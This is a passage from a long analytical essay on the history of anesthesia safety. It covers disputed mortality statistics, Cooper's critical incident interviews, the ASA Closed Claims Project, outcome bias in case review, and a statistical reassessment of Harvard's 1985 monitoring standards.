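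With those reservations, it is fair to say that the rate of anesthetic deaths among surgical patients in richer countries has fallen by about one order of magnitude. Saying that it has fallen by "orders of magnitude" would overstate the improvement. The plural might be accurate for some group, such as healthy patients having minor surgery, but showing this would require a rate for the same group in the 1950s. The rate for healthy patients may already have been low by then. One early report that Lagasse discusses found no anesthetic deaths among its grade I patients.

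### Lagasse's challenge

Besides doubting the Institute of Medicine's number, Lagasse argued that there was not enough evidence of any recent decline in anesthesia-related mortality, and that the rate had been fairly stable.

His first evidence was a review of papers published since 1966. He found 23 death rates, from studies covering 1955 to 1992, that ranged from 1 in 1,388 anesthetics to 1 in 85,708. He plotted them on a control chart, which factories use to tell whether a change in the number of defective products is more than random variation. The chart flags any point more than three standard deviations from the average, and any seven points in a row that rise, fall or stay on one side of the average. The rates showed no trend over time, but most were outside the three-standard-deviation limits, so chance alone didn't explain the differences between studies. Anesthesia might have been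 safer in some places than in others, or the researchers might have been counting different things.

His second piece of evidence came from two hospital networks where he had supervised the review of deaths. A suburban network gave 37,924 anesthetics between 1992 and 1994, and an urban network gave 146,548 between 1995 and 1999. At each network, a committee of anesthesiologists examined every death during a procedure or in the two days after, and decided whether human error by the anesthesia staff had contributed. If equipment failed despite proper use, for example, the committee called it a system error and did not count the death as anesthesia-related.

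The committees found 3 such deaths among 115 in the suburban network and 11 among 232 in the urban one. The rates were almost identical, at 1 in 12,641 and 1 in 13,322. The combined rate was about 76 per million, about fifteen times the Institute's figure.

Lagasse could also get a much lower rate from the same records by narrowing the definition. Anesthesia staff had made a major contribution to four of the 14 deaths, and counting only those gives a rate of 1 in 46,118. Only one of those four patients was of grade I or II. Patients of those grades received 126,711 anesthetics, so their rate was 1 in 126,711. That is almost ten times lower than the rate based on all 14 deaths, although the hospitals and the standard of care were the same.

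This is a convincing objection to the figure of 1 in 200,000, but much less convincing evidence that safety had stopped improving. The suburban network had only three deaths, too few to establish a rate. By the usual statistical formula, its true rate could have been anywhere from about 16 to 230 per million, so the risk could have halved or doubled between the two periods without the data showing it. The two periods also come from different hospitals. Lagasse's control chart omits studies published before 1966, including Beecher and Todd's, because his database did not go back that far. He acknowledged that the older studies suggest anesthesia had become safer.

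Jeffrey Cooper and David Gaba replied in the same journal with *No myth: anesthesia is a model for addressing patient safety*. As the title indicates, they were defending the specialty's approach to safety, not a claim about how far its death rate has fallen. Gaba (2000), in *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care*, had already described anesthesiology as the leading medical specialty in addressing safety. He thought one reason was that anesthesia is dangerous and has no therapeutic benefit of its own, so anesthetists tend to be averse to risk. They could deserve that reputation even if deaths had stopped falling in 1980. The second premise of the argument about AI is about deaths, so the reputation isn't enough to support it.

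The later meta-analysis partly supports both sides. Deaths due only to anesthesia fell slowly after the 1970s and 1980s, from 52 to 34 per million. But deaths to which anesthesia contributed, which are closer to what Lagasse counted, fell by more than half. That larger drop is hard to reconcile with a stable rate, unless later researchers were less willing to blame the anesthetic.

### National figures

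Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. Boehm reports that deaths caused by anesthesia in New South Wales fell from 180 per million anesthetics in 1960 to 38 in 1984, a little under fivefold. In France, a survey published in 1986 found 260 anesthesia-related deaths per million, including 75 due to anesthesia alone. A survey for 1999 found 47 anesthesia-related deaths per million, including 6.9 due to anesthesia alone. In about two decades, the first rate fell more than fivefold and the second about elevenfold. Boehm's table lists even higher rates for the earlier survey than his text does, so the fall may have been larger.

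The most comprehensive American figures come from death certificates. In *Epidemiology of anesthesia-related mortality in the United States, 1999-2005* (2009), Li and colleagues searched the national files for 46 codes that refer to anesthesia or anesthetics, such as those for overdose or for complications during labor. They found 2,211 deaths in seven years and estimated a rate of 8.2 per million hospital surgical discharges. Anesthesia was the underlying cause in 241 of the deaths, about 34 a year, and a contributing factor in the rest. Almost half of the 2,211 deaths had codes for an overdose of anesthetics.

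Dividing 641 by 8.2 gives a ratio of 78, which is just as misleading as 128. Beecher and Todd examined each death to find its cause, but a death certificate mentions anesthesia only if the person who fills it in suspects the anesthetic and writes it down. The denominators also differ, since hospital discharges exclude patients who go home the same day, and one hospital stay can involve several anesthetics.

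In *Anesthesia-related mortality* (2009), a letter about the American study, de Saint Maurice, Aouba and colleagues objected that the codes do not carry enough detail. André Lienhart, who co-wrote the letter, had led the French survey for 1999. That survey's rate of 47 per million is nearly six times the American one, although the two countries practice similar medicine. Boehm observes that the two studies look alike at first glance, and that estimates of anesthesia's role vary considerably with how hard researchers look for the deaths.

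Boehm also cites a German analysis of 1,364,678 patients, published in 2014, that found 7.3 anesthesia-related deaths per million. All the German patients were ASA grade I or II, so the similar rate does not necessarily confirm the American one.

More recent estimates vary widely. *Mortality and cardiac arrest rates of emergency surgery* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites studies published between 2011 and 2020 in which anesthesia-related death rates ranged from 0 to about 216 per million in the most developed countries, and from 0 to about 951 per million in the next most developed group.

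### Poorer countries

In poorer countries, the meta-analysis found 101 deaths per million due only to anesthesia in the 1970s and 1980s and 141 in the 1990s and 2000s. This is not good evidence of a rise, because the rates are based on only 36 and 32 deaths and their margins of error overlap. Deaths to which anesthesia contributed did increase significantly, but the earliest figure is based on only 58 deaths, and hospitals may also have become better at reporting. The difference between richer and poorer countries is clearer than the trend. By the later period, a patient in a poorer country was between five and six times as likely to die from anesthesia alone as one in a richer country.

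Brazil has the most detailed recent national data. *Perioperative and anesthesia-related cardiac arrest and mortality rates in Brazil* (Braz, Braz and colleagues, 2020) combined 11 studies covering 719,273 anesthetics. The estimated rate of anesthesia-related deaths fell from 175 per million before 1990 to 67 afterwards, but the fall was not statistically significant. The earlier figure comes from nine deaths at a single hospital, and the later one could plausibly be anything from 9 to 166. A recent American study cited in the paper found a rate of 28 per million.

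One of the Brazilian hospitals reported no anesthesia-related deaths in 55,002 anesthetics. Under a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, if nobody dies among *n* patients, the true death rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Here that is about 55 per million, eleven times the Institute of Medicine's figure. A hospital would need 600,000 anesthetics without a death to show that its rate is below 5 per million.

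Cardiac arrests are more common than deaths, so changes in their rate are easier to detect. In Brazil, anesthesia-related arrests fell from 1,439 to 390 per million, a clear improvement. Koga, El Dib and colleagues (2015), in *Anesthesia-Related and Perioperative Cardiac Arrest in Low- and High-Income Countries*, compared arrest rates before and after 1990 in 53 studies from 21 countries. The rate fell from 230 to 70 per million in richer countries and from 920 to 450 in poorer ones, though the fall in poorer countries could have been due to chance. Anesthesia may well have become safer in many poorer countries, but the statistics do not yet show it reliably.

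### Deaths from all causes around surgery

Even where anesthesia is now very safe, surgical patients are far more likely to die from their illness or a complication of the operation than from the anesthetic. In the latest period that Bainbridge and colleagues studied, 1,176 patients per million died of any cause, about 35 times as many as died from anesthesia alone. Most of their studies counted deaths for only one or two days after the operation. Boehm cites an international study of 44,814 patients in which 0.5 percent died, or 5,000 per million.

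Whether deaths appear to have fallen can also depend on how long after surgery they are counted. Guo and colleagues pooled 35 studies of emergency surgery, where patients are often gravely ill and doctors have little time to prepare. Perioperative deaths, mostly counted during the operation or in the first two days, fell from 22,700 per million before 2000 to 4,600 afterwards. Deaths within 30 days went from 34,600 per million to 29,200, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different studies and the earlier 30-day rate is based on only about 6,000 patients. One possible explanation is that better care during and just after the operation only delays some deaths by a few days.

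## How were the causes of anesthetic accidents found?

Preventing anesthetic deaths requires knowing what went wrong in particular cases, not just the death rate. By the 1970s, those cases were too rare for most doctors to learn much from their own. Bainbridge and colleagues found a rate of 52 deaths per million due to anesthesia alone for the 1970s and 1980s. At that rate, a doctor who gave 1,000 anesthetics a year would see one such death about every 19 years. To learn from more cases, researchers asked anesthetists about near misses as well as accidents, and pooled records of serious injuries from many hospitals.

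### Cooper's interviews

The idea of studying near misses came from aviation. In 1954 John Flanagan described the critical incident technique, which investigators had used to study accidents in the training of military pilots. Investigators using the technique ask people to describe particular events in their work that had, or could have had, important consequences. Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues adapted it to anesthesia. They defined a critical incident as an error or equipment failure that harmed a patient, or could have if nobody had caught it.

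*Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978) describes interviews with 47 anesthesiologists, some still in training, at one city teaching hospital. They described 359 preventable incidents, between one and 15 per person. The researchers recorded 23 categories of detail about the incidents and used a computer to look for patterns.

Human error accounted for 82 percent of the incidents and equipment failure for 14 percent. The other 16 incidents fitted neither category. The most common incident was a disconnected breathing circuit, in which a hose comes loose and the patient stops receiving gas from the machine. The next most common were accidental changes in gas flow and syringe swaps, in which the anesthetist injects the wrong drug. The ten most common also included problems with the gas supply, disconnected intravenous lines, and removing the breathing tube too soon.

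Earlier researchers had mostly started from deaths. Pierce, in *Looking back on the anesthesia critical incident studies*, quotes Cooper's team as saying that no one had studied the process of error "regardless of final outcome". If a hose comes off and the anesthetist notices at once, the patient is fine and no mortality committee reviews the case. But the hose came off for the same reasons as in fatal cases, and these harmless incidents are much more common, so researchers can learn more from them.

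The 82 percent figure compares human error with equipment failure among preventable incidents. Cooper's team counted an incident as preventable only if the anesthetist had clearly departed from accepted practice or a piece of equipment had stopped working normally, and they left out doubtful cases, so nearly every incident had to be one or the other. The figure doesn't measure how often patients come to harm when nobody has made a mistake. The team also didn't know what fraction of their incidents the anesthesiologists had remembered or chosen to mention, so they could discuss only relative frequencies.

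The team found that equipment design had contributed to many of the human errors, as had inexperience, poor communication, haste and distraction. Richard Cook, of the University of Chicago, later complained that accident investigations normally stop once they find an error, so nobody learns anything more. Cooper's interviews were useful because they also covered the circumstances behind the errors. According to *From the Literature*, a column in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter, at least a third of the incidents Cooper's group studied involved mental errors by people who were vigilant, so telling them to pay more attention would not have helped.

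One hospital may not be typical. Early results from a second hospital were similar for most kinds of incident, but differed on the effects of one anesthetist relieving another during an operation. At the second hospital, these handovers caused as many incidents as they revealed. The team concluded that relief was probably good practice only if the person leaving carefully passed on information and responsibility.

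Anesthetists in Australia turned the interviews into a permanent reporting system in 1988. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992) describes a talk by William Runciman on the system's progress. By the time of the talk, 80 hospitals had joined. About 6 percent of the early reports involved the wrong drug, and in most of those the anesthetist had injected it from a correctly labeled syringe. Runciman preferred incident reports to investigations of actual accidents because people withhold so much information after an accident.

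### The insurers' files

Fear of lawsuits is one reason people withhold information, but lawsuits also produce detailed records. In the early 1980s anesthesiologists made up 3 percent of insured American doctors but accounted for 11 percent of the money paid for injuries to patients. Their insurance premiums rose sharply. In 1984 Ellison Pierce, then president of the ASA, started several programs to prevent injuries, including the Closed Claims Project. Frederick Cheney, who directed the project, explains how it worked in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (1999).

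A claim is closed once the insurer has finished with it, whether or not the patient was paid. The file typically contains the hospital and anesthesia records, statements from the staff, expert opinions, summaries of sworn testimony, and the amount paid. Volunteer anesthesiologists visited the insurance companies, read the files there, and filled in a standard form with detailed instructions. They recorded what had injured the patient, how severe the injury was, and whether the care had been appropriate. For some analyses they also judged whether better monitoring would have prevented the injury.

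One of the project's own anesthesiologists then checked the reviewer's judgments about cause and care. If he doubted them, he passed the case to a colleague, and if they still disagreed, three of them discussed it and decided. The staff entered the claim in the database without identifying the patient, doctor, hospital or insurer. By 1999 they had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers. They left out dental injuries, whose causes were already well understood.

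The investigators searched the database for groups of similar injuries, proposed an explanation, and published it in a journal. The ASA's committees could then use the findings to write standards or guidelines for the whole specialty.

### Fourteen healthy patients

The project's first important discovery concerned spinal anesthesia, in which the anesthetist injects a local anesthetic into the fluid around the spinal cord. The injection numbs the lower body, and the patient can stay awake. It also blocks the sympathetic nerves, which normally keep blood vessels narrow and speed up the heart.

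The first 900 claims included 14 cases in which a healthy patient's heart suddenly stopped during spinal anesthesia. Caplan, Ward and colleagues (1988) examined each case in detail, and the APSF newsletter summarized their study in *From the Literature*. On average, the first sign of trouble came only 1.6 minutes after the last confirmation that the patient's breathing and circulation were adequate. Resuscitation began another 1.6 minutes later. Even so, six patients died in the hospital, and only one of the eight survivors recovered well enough to manage daily life independently.

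The reviewers found nothing obviously wrong with the basic care. Experienced doctors had chosen suitable patients, did not seem to have sedated them too heavily, and had watched them adequately. But when the reviewers compared the cases, they found two patterns.

Seven of the 14 patients had received enough sedation to look comfortably asleep and stop speaking spontaneously. Six of these seven turned blue before their hearts stopped, which suggests that they were already short of oxygen. The second pattern was that doctors gave ephedrine and atropine early in the resuscitation but waited until about five minutes after it began to give epinephrine, a stronger drug that narrows the blood vessels. Because the sympathetic nerves were blocked, the vessels were wide open and much of the blood had probably pooled in them, so chest compressions would have pushed too little blood to the brain.

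Caplan and colleagues recommended a pulse oximeter for sedated patients, epinephrine early in the treatment of a suddenly slow heartbeat, and a full resuscitation dose as soon as the heart stops. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in arterial blood by shining light through a finger or ear. They admitted they did not fully understand why the hearts had stopped. Some of the arrests may have been caused by low oxygen that nobody noticed. In a panel described in *ASA Panel Examines Improved Anesthesia Mortality/Morbidity* (Eichhorn, 1990), an insurance executive said investigators had reached that conclusion about the sudden cardiac arrests in his company's claims. The recommendations were sensible under either explanation, since the oximeter detects low oxygen and epinephrine counteracts the widening of the blood vessels.

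An anesthetist who saw only one of these arrests could easily have blamed bad luck or a personal mistake, but 14 together were much harder to dismiss. Cheney notes that later reports by other doctors confirmed that heart rate and blood pressure can fall suddenly and that early drug treatment works. Even so, *Cardiac Arrests During Spinal Anesthesia* (Pollard, 2001) reports that arrests continued at a rate of about one per 1,000 spinal anesthetics. By then the database contained 170 arrests during spinal or epidural anesthesia, and almost 90 percent had ended in brain damage or death.

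### Injuries to breathing

The spinal arrests were a small group with an unexpected cause. The largest group in the database had a more familiar one. *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990), by Caplan, Posner, Ward and Cheney, covers 1,541 claims, of which 522, or 34 percent, involved breathing. Patients died or suffered brain damage in 85 percent of these cases. Three kinds of event accounted for nearly three-quarters of them:

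| Event | Claims | Share of respiratory claims |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate ventilation | 196 | 38% |
| Esophageal intubation | 94 | 18% |
| Difficult intubation | 87 | 17% |

Reviewers classified a case as "inadequate ventilation" when too little oxygen had clearly reached the patient, or too little carbon dioxide had left, but they could not identify the exact cause. They still considered the care substandard in 90 percent of these cases.

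In esophageal intubation, the breathing tube is in the gullet instead of the windpipe. Anesthetists commonly check the tube's position by listening to the chest with a stethoscope. In 48 percent of the esophageal intubation cases with a record of this check, the anesthetist wrongly concluded that the tube was in the windpipe. That figure overstates how often listening fails, because an anesthetist who hears the mistake and moves the tube usually prevents harm and no claim follows, so the files contain mostly failures. But the cases do show that a careful anesthetist can listen and still be wrong, which is a good reason to require another test. Measuring exhaled carbon dioxide provides one, because the gas comes from the lungs and not from the stomach.

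Difficult intubation means that the anesthetist has trouble getting the tube into the windpipe. Reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented only 36 percent of injuries from difficult intubation, compared with 72 percent of respiratory injuries overall. A monitor can show that the tube is in the wrong place, but the anesthetist still needs a plan for what to try next. In 1993 the ASA published guidelines for managing a difficult airway.

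Cheney says that the ASA's standards committee considered the respiratory findings when it required pulse oximetry during surgery and a carbon dioxide check after intubation. He says the claims were the only substantial national evidence available at the time, but he doesn't say that the committee would have done nothing without them.

### What claims leave out

The project's insurers covered about 14,500 of the roughly 23,000 anesthesiologists practicing in the United States, but nobody knew how many anesthetics those doctors gave. The investigators therefore could not calculate the risk of an injury from the claims alone. Pollard's figure of one arrest per 1,000 spinal anesthetics, for example, required other data.

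Trends are difficult to interpret for the same reason. Death and brain damage made up 56 percent of claims in the 1970s and 31 percent in the early 1990s, which looks like a great improvement. Suppose, though, that 100 claims in the earlier period included 56 severe injuries and 44 lesser ones. If the severe injuries stayed at 56 while the lesser ones rose to 125, the severe share would be

56 / (56 + 125) ≈ 31%,

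although just as many patients had died or suffered brain damage. Cheney acknowledged this problem but thought falling insurance premiums implied that severe injuries really had become less common. Lagasse (2006), in *To See or Not to See*, answered that premiums could also have fallen because insurers and doctors had become readier to settle small claims.

Malpractice claims are also an unrepresentative sample of injuries. Edbril and Lagasse (1999), in *Relationship between Malpractice Litigation and Human Errors*, compared lawsuits with the results of internal reviews at a university hospital over three years. The reviewers identified 13 disabling injuries caused by the anesthesia staff's mistakes. None of these were among the 18 cases in which patients or their families took or threatened legal action. One of the 13 was a death from an undetected esophageal intubation, the kind of accident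 for which the Closed Claims Project is best known. The project's database would not have included this death because it did not lead to a claim.

The numbers behind this result are small. With no lawsuits among 13 injuries, the true share that led to legal action could still have been as high as about one in five. Most of the 18 legal actions were only letters warning of a possible suit, and just one had become a closed claim by the end of the study. Edbril and Lagasse relied on the hospital's own anesthesiologists to decide which injuries were due to error. The anesthesiologists may have been wrong, though Edbril and Lagasse thought the legal system was more likely to be wrong.

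Claims are more useful for finding hazards because they are not limited to negligence. APSF's *ASA Closed Claims Study Tallies 8 Publications* (1990) reports that the chance of an insurer paying was greater than 40 percent even when reviewers considered the care appropriate. If only the patients of careless doctors had filed claims, the investigators would probably have missed the cardiac arrests during spinal anesthesia.

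Claims also took about five years after the injury to reach the database. In 1999, six years after the ASA issued its guidelines on difficult airways, Cheney was still waiting for enough new claims to judge whether the guidelines had worked. If a new drug or technique had been injuring people, many more patients could have received it before the first claims about it reached the database. Incident reports can arrive within days if people are willing to write them.

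### The same care with a different outcome

Reviewers of malpractice files know how each case ended, and this can affect how they judge the doctor. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) studied this effect with medical decisions and gambles. People judged the same decision more harshly if it happened to turn out badly, even though they had all the information available to the person who made it.

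Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether anesthesiologists had the same bias. They took 21 real cases in which patients had suffered either temporary or permanent injuries. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only the outcome, replacing a temporary injury with a plausible permanent one or the reverse. They randomly divided the cases into sets and asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to judge the care, showing each of them only one version of any case.

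The reviewers were much more likely to call the care inappropriate when the injury was permanent. According to Cooper, this happened whichever version was true. Since the doctors did the same things in both versions, only the stated outcome could explain the difference.

The experiment weakens some of the project's findings more than others. Nearly all of the respiratory claims involved severe injuries, so reviewers were probably too harsh when they judged that care was substandard in 90 percent of one group, or that monitoring would have prevented 72 percent of the injuries. Hindsight has much less effect on a reviewer's findings about whether the tube was in the gullet or how many minutes passed before someone gave epinephrine.

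Agreement among reviewers does not remove the bias, because they can all share it. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anesthesiologists assessed 48 accidents and agreed more often than chance would explain. A later study that Cooper describes found fair to good agreement about permanent injuries but only slight agreement about temporary ones. Cheney thought some of the agreement about permanent injuries might reflect reviewers' greater tendency to condemn the care in those cases. In Britain, John Lunn said the national inquiry into deaths after surgery had stopped looking for the "causes" of anesthetic deaths because reviewers' judgments varied too much.

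### Could the drugs have been to blame?

Arthur Keats, an anesthesiologist at the Texas Heart Institute, had a deeper objection to this kind of review. In a March 1978 lecture, published as *What Do We Know about Anesthetic Mortality?* (Keats, 1979), he argued that reviewers blamed error for so many deaths because they did not consider that the drugs themselves could kill. Anesthesia is rarely given flawlessly, so reviewers who assume that a death had an avoidable cause can usually find something the anesthetist should have done differently, whether or not it killed the patient.

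Chloroform partly supports Keats's view, because even a light dose could cause a fatal heart rhythm. Pierce quotes two other anesthesiologists, Tinker and Roberts, who thought people assumed error partly because the specialty had long been in the habit of blaming itself. Cooper's interviews could not settle the question because his team had excluded any incident that was not clearly preventable.

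The best reply comes from a study that started with all anesthetics given and looked for drug reactions as well as mistakes. Keenan, Boyan and Eichhorn (1986), in *From the Literature*, describe 163,240 anesthetics at the Medical College of Virginia over 15 years. Reviewers attributed 27 cardiac arrests solely to anesthesia, and 14 of those patients died. They found a specific error in 20 of the 27. They also saw unusual individual reactions to drugs, but none caused an arrest.

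The reviewers knew the outcomes, so some of the 20 errors may have been harmless. But error would still be a leading cause unless Keats's explanation applied to many of these cases. His explanation is also implausible for the clearest accidents in the claims files. A patient whose breathing tube is in the gullet will die of hypoxia unless someone notices, so a hidden effect of the drug isn't needed to explain the death.

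The spinal arrests are the best evidence for Keats's view. Caplan and colleagues wrote of an "almost irresistible tendency" to assume negligence after such disasters, yet concluded that the basic care had been adequate. Keats praised their work in an accompanying editorial, *Anesthesia mortality* (1988), subtitled "a new mechanism". José Roberto Nocite, a Brazilian anesthesiologist, cited the same cases to support Keats. But the arrests also show that a death can be preventable without being anyone's fault. The anesthetic had probably opened the patients' blood vessels and slowed their hearts, as it normally does, and the doctors had followed the usual practice. Giving epinephrine several minutes earlier might still have saved some of the patients.

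## What did the Harvard monitoring standards change?

In 1985 the anesthesia departments of Harvard's nine teaching hospitals studied their own malpractice claims and then made some basic monitoring compulsory. Insurance premiums fell afterwards, and major accidents seem to have become rarer, but there were too few accidents to show that the standards were the reason.

### How the standards came about

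In April 1982 the American network ABC broadcast *The Deep Sleep: 6000 Will Die or Suffer Brain Damage*, a documentary about anesthetic accidents. Ellison Pierce, soon to be the ASA's president, had collected accident reports from across the country, and a friend's daughter had died during dental surgery because nobody noticed that her breathing tube was in her esophagus. Eichhorn (2024) writes in *APSF 2023 Pierce Memorial Lecture Relates Anesthesia Monitoring and Technology* that the public attention helped Pierce start the ASA's safety programs.

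In 1984 Pierce, Jeffrey Cooper and Richard Kitz held an international conference in Boston on preventable anesthetic deaths and injuries. Right afterwards they conceived the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), and Pierce became its first president. They wanted it to involve doctors, nurse anesthetists, manufacturers and regulators but stay independent of government and large organizations. Pierce asked John Eichhorn, a Harvard anesthesiologist who had once been a newspaper reporter, to create and edit its newsletter.

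At about the same time, CRICO, the company that insured Harvard's doctors, told the heads of anesthesia that their specialty cost too much. Anesthesia accounted for 3 percent of the doctors but 12 percent of the payouts, and its share of payouts was also disproportionate in the rest of the country. CRICO asked them to prevent the injuries. Other insurers generally dealt with such costs by fighting claims hard and lobbying for limits on payments, as Cooper recalled in *CRICO’s Patient Safety Leadership*, a letter to the trade magazine PSQH.

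They appointed a committee with Eichhorn as chairman and Cooper as a member. It studied all the anesthesia claims from 1976, when the company was founded, to 1984. In most of the catastrophes, the anesthetist had failed to notice a problem with the patient's ventilation. The committee decided that inadequate monitoring was the most important thing the cases shared, and wrote minimum requirements for monitoring every patient.

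### What the standards required

*Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring??* (Gravenstein, 1986) printed most of the Harvard text. Gravenstein dates its adoption to 25 March 1985 and a revision to 3 July, while Eichhorn gives 1 July as the date of adoption. The ASA approved a similar national list in October 1986 (Eichhorn, 2020, *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*).

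| | Harvard, 1985 | ASA, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Anesthetist in the room throughout | Required | Required |
| Blood pressure and heart rate every five minutes | Required | Required |
| Continuous display of the heart's electrical activity | Required | Required |
| Alarm for a disconnected ventilator | Required | Required |
| Measurement of oxygen in the gas supplied | Required | Required |
| Monitoring of ventilation | Continuous, by any listed method | Required; capnography only encouraged |
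| Monitoring of circulation | Continuous, by any listed method | Required, by various methods |
| Pulse oximetry | Not required | Encouraged |
| Means of measuring temperature | Must be available | Must be available |

The most important requirement was continuous attention to breathing and circulation. Eichhorn describes an older habit of looking around about every five minutes, writing down the vital signs, and sometimes returning to a crossword puzzle. Some anesthetists left a patient on a ventilator while they took a break. If a hose came loose just after one of these checks, the patient could go almost five minutes without oxygen before anyone looked again.

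Capnography, which measures carbon dioxide in exhaled gas, was one of several ways to meet the Harvard requirement to monitor ventilation. An anesthetist could also watch the breathing bag or listen to the chest, although listening had misled many of the anesthetists in the esophageal intubation claims.

Pulse oximeters were just coming into wider use. Cooper recalled that the committee expected influential older colleagues to resist them, and that it nearly split over the decision to leave them out. But Eichhorn recalled that oximetry was one of the permitted methods. The standards list pulse plethysmography, a tracing of the pulse that an oximeter can also provide, so both recollections may be partly right.

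Leaving out the disputed device probably made the standards easier to accept. *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) reported little dissent. The standards excluded epidural pain relief during labor for practical reasons and made allowances for emergencies and other unusual circumstances.

### Why compulsion mattered

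The Arizona Society of Anesthesiologists had already issued written recommendations for monitoring in February 1985: an oxygen analyzer, a pressure alarm on the ventilator, and any two of blood pressure measurement, a heart tracing and a stethoscope. The Harvard committee called its rules "standards" instead of "recommendations" because the word "standards" had legal force. Eichhorn expected that a doctor who willfully ignored a published standard of care would automatically lose the malpractice case if a patient was injured.

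Most anesthetists already did much of what the standards required, so the rules would have changed little for the average patient. But insurance data showed that many accidents had happened without even basic monitoring. If most accidents happen to the patients of a careless minority, a rule that changes only that minority's behavior can still prevent many accidents.

Insurers added a financial incentive. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) describes a 1987 agreement between Massachusetts anesthesiologists and the state's Joint Underwriting Association, an insurer separate from Harvard's. Doctors who followed the ASA standards and used pulse oximetry and capnography where appropriate received discounts of 15 or 20 percent. A Texas insurer offered a discount of 6 percent and later 25 percent, and a Louisiana insurer required pulse oximeters.

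Some doctors objected to making particular devices mandatory. Priano (1990), in *PACU Oximeters Criticized*, argued that mandatory oximetry hid incompetence among anesthetists and made trainees depend on monitors instead of developing clinical skills. Gravenstein was more sympathetic to common rules, but he pointed out in 1986 that no scientific evidence showed they would help the average patient. He expected doctors to follow them anyway, because it is hard to refuse a precaution that respected experts recommend and that might help.

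### Were there fewer accidents?

The main study of the standards' results is Eichhorn's *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring* (1989). Among 1,001,000 patients of ASA grade I or II at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988, he found 11 major accidents (deaths, brain damage and cardiac arrests) due solely to anesthesia. Only one happened after the hospitals adopted the standards.

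To judge whether this could be chance, we need to know how many anesthetics the hospitals gave before and after the change. If they gave 757,000 before and 244,000 after, the accident rate would have fallen from about 13 per million to about 4. At the earlier rate, the hospitals would have expected about three accidents in the later period, and they had one. The figure of 244,000 is consistent with Pierce (1989). *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* puts the number at about 280,000 in the three and a half years after August 1985.

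If the standards made no difference, each of the 11 accidents had a 24.4 percent chance of falling in the later period, since 244,000 is 24.4 percent of 1,001,000. The probability that no more than one of them did so is

0.756¹¹ + 11 × 0.244 × 0.756¹⁰ ≈ 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21.

So even useless standards would produce a result this good about one time in five. Researchers usually want that probability to be below 5 percent, a threshold the study had almost no chance of reaching. Even if no accidents had followed the ten earlier ones, the probability would have been 0.756¹⁰, or about 6 percent. The result therefore isn't evidence that the standards failed, either.

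*Pulse oximetry and capnography in anaesthetic practice* (Duncan and Cohen, 1991) gives different figures for the same hospitals: 11 accidents in 682,000 anesthetics before the standards and one in 319,000 afterwards. With these figures, the same calculation gives about 7 percent. Duncan and Cohen wrote that the difference was not statistically significant and was unlikely to become so until 2030. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, an evidence review that Islam and Auerbach wrote for the US government, also says the difference was not significant, but it counts 11 accidents in total, while Duncan and Cohen's figures add up to 12.

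The choice of starting date can make the record look better than this. Pierce reported that the Harvard hospitals had not had one major accident during an operation since August 1985, but the only accident under the standards happened that month, just after they took effect. With Pierce's 280,000 anesthetics, the probability of getting such a result by chance is about 16 percent if that accident is counted in the later period, and about 3 percent if the count starts after it and moves it into the earlier period. It may be reasonable to give a new rule a month to take hold, but researchers need to decide that before they know when the accidents happened.

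Even if the standards caused the whole improvement, the accidents they prevented were very rare. By Duncan and Cohen's figures, anesthetists would have to monitor about 77,500 patients to prevent one major accident. Doctors would have to screen about 1,600 women in their fifties with mammography to prevent one death. Duncan and Cohen caution that such comparisons are of limited use because the studies used different methods. Monitoring also costs little per patient because a hospital can use each monitor for many operations.

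### Would monitoring have prevented the earlier accidents?

Eichhorn also examined each accident. Eight of the 11 happened because the patient was not ventilated or did not get enough oxygen, and he judged these preventable. He concluded that the new monitoring would have prevented most of the earlier accidents, which had accounted for 88 percent of the insurer's anesthesia payouts.

This is plausible, since a disconnection alarm sounds when the ventilator hose comes off and an oxygen analyzer warns of a bad gas mixture. But the committee had written the standards in response to the hospitals' own accidents, so the standards were bound to fit those cases well. Eichhorn had also chaired the committee and knew how every case had ended. A better test would be whether the standards could prevent accidents the committee had not seen.

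Tinker and colleagues asked a similar question about 1,175 malpractice claims from 17 insurers in *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989). According to Duncan and Cohen, the reviewers thought better monitoring could have prevented more than a third of the injuries. This is useful evidence from a much wider group of hospitals, but it doesn't test the Harvard standards. The reviewers considered any monitor available at the time of the review, even if it had not existed when the patient was injured. They also could not tell whether a more attentive anesthetist could have prevented the same injuries without the additional monitors.

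### What the premiums show

Eichhorn thinks the fall in insurance premiums is probably the most significant evidence for the standards. Premiums for Harvard's anesthesiologists fell by 66 percent between 1986 and 1991, a figure he gives from personal experience. He argues that insurers would not have lowered their prices unless accidents had become fewer and less severe.

An anesthesiologist's premium was a base rate for the lowest-risk doctors multiplied by a factor for the specialty. By 1989 CRICO had lowered the factor for anesthesia from 5 to 3, which alone would reduce the premium by 40 percent. The rest of the 66 percent reduction must have come from later cuts in the factor or from a lower base rate, which would have benefited other doctors too. Holzer (1989) confirms in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses* that a 33 percent cut that year included a general reduction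 for all specialties at Harvard. Holzer, who worked for the insurer's risk management foundation, credited the profession's safety efforts but admitted he had no scientific analysis to support this.

The factor is better evidence than the premium because it compares anesthesia with other specialties. But other insurers lowered it too. St. Paul, a national company, reduced it from 5 to 3.5. *Anesthesia Claims Decrease*, a December 1986 article by Wood, reported that claims against anesthesiologists were already becoming less frequent at St. Paul. The ASA had adopted its standards only two months earlier, so they could not have started that decline.

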